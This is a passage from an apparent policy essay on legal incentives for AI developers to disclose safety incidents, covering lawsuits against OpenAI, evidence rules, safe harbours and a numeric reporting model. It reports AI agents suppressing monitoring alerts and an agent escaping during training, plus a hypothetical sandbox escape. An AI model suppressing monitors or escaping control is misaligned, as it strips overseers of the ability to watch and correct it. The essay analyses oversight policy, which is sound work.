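A different lawsuit does allege a failure to report, but it concerns a user's behaviour. On September 21 British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February, in which eight victims died. The province says OpenAI should have warned the police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It also alleges that reviewers recommended contacting the authorities, but leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia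 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

A call to the police would not have required OpenAI to pause anything, so C was close to zero. If the allegation is true, the company's leaders misjudged the danger or gave too much weight to other concerns, such as the user's privacy. Better incentives may not correct that kind of mistake, but a rule that let reviewers refer a case themselves might.

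### Protecting the report but not the conduct

California's lawsuit supports the argument that punishment after disclosure deters candour, because the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press reports that Bonta cited an October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had also admitted in August that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That admission helps other developers learn from the attack, but it also helps a plaintiff argue that the attack was foreseeable, so the next company's lawyers may delete a similar one.

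Under California's evidence rules, a plaintiff cannot use safety improvements a company made after an accident to prove that it was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. The plaintiff can generally use the company's public statements, however. The rules therefore give some protection to OpenAI's new safeguards but not to its explanation of why it needed them. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but does not bar the state from using a report against the company that sent it.

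The argument against immunity is that it would excuse negligence. A developer could run dangerous tests in a weak sandbox, report the escape on time and owe nothing. It would still pay for any pause, so it would have some reason to be careful, but the organisations it harmed would get no compensation. Lawsuits also produce information that companies would not volunteer. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, says that exchanging evidence could give a fuller account of what happened. The public may learn less if the two sides settle.

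OpenAI's behaviour so far gives limited support to the fear that enforcement silences companies. After the states' August letter, it published a detailed technical report, a disclosure policy and several more incidents. It may have done so because it was already under scrutiny and expected the facts to come out. Developers under less scrutiny might react differently, and it is too early to tell how the November lawsuit has changed anyone's behaviour.

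Environmental regulators have longer experience with self-reporting. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them or if the law gave them immunity. The condition predicts both effects, since enforcement raises q and immunity lowers R. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. A safe harbour for AI developers could likewise bring in mostly trivial cases while serious ones stay hidden.

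Congress has already passed a law that protects a company's report without protecting the conduct it describes. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, courts may not admit as evidence a required report or documents a company creates solely to prepare it. Regulators may not punish the company using information they obtained solely through the report. Courts can still consider logs and emails that existed independently of the report.

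A similar rule for AI would have to specify whether officials may use a protected report to investigate further. California's complaint describes an incident on September 20 in which an OpenAI agent escaped during training. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK. If OpenAI had sent the state a protected report, the report could not be used as evidence, but officials could use it to identify which logs to request, and those logs would show the two-hour delay. The aviation rule also protects information derived from a report, so it could block that request. Because there are so few AI developers and outsiders can see so little of their work, copying the aviation rule would come close to granting immunity for the conduct, so a rule for AI should let officials request the logs.

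That choice leaves the company with some legal exposure, so the law also needs a penalty for concealment. Suppose the limited safe harbour lowers R from 50 to 20 in the earlier example, and a new penalty raises L from 2,000 to 2,500. The company then reports once q exceeds 0.128 (320 divided by 2,500). With full immunity and no new penalty, it would report only once q exceeded 0.15. In this example, the limited safe harbour and the penalty together produce more reporting than full immunity alone, and victims keep their right to sue.

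A company should get protection only if it sends the authority a complete report on time, and should lose it for lying, for acting deliberately or for continuing a run it said it had stopped. A company that reports only after a whistleblower has exposed the problem should get less protection than one that reported first, but enough to give it a reason to disclose the rest. Protection should cover only the incidents described in the report. A developer that reported 27 incidents and left out 53 would then have no protection for the 53, and would face the concealment penalty if the law required it to report them.
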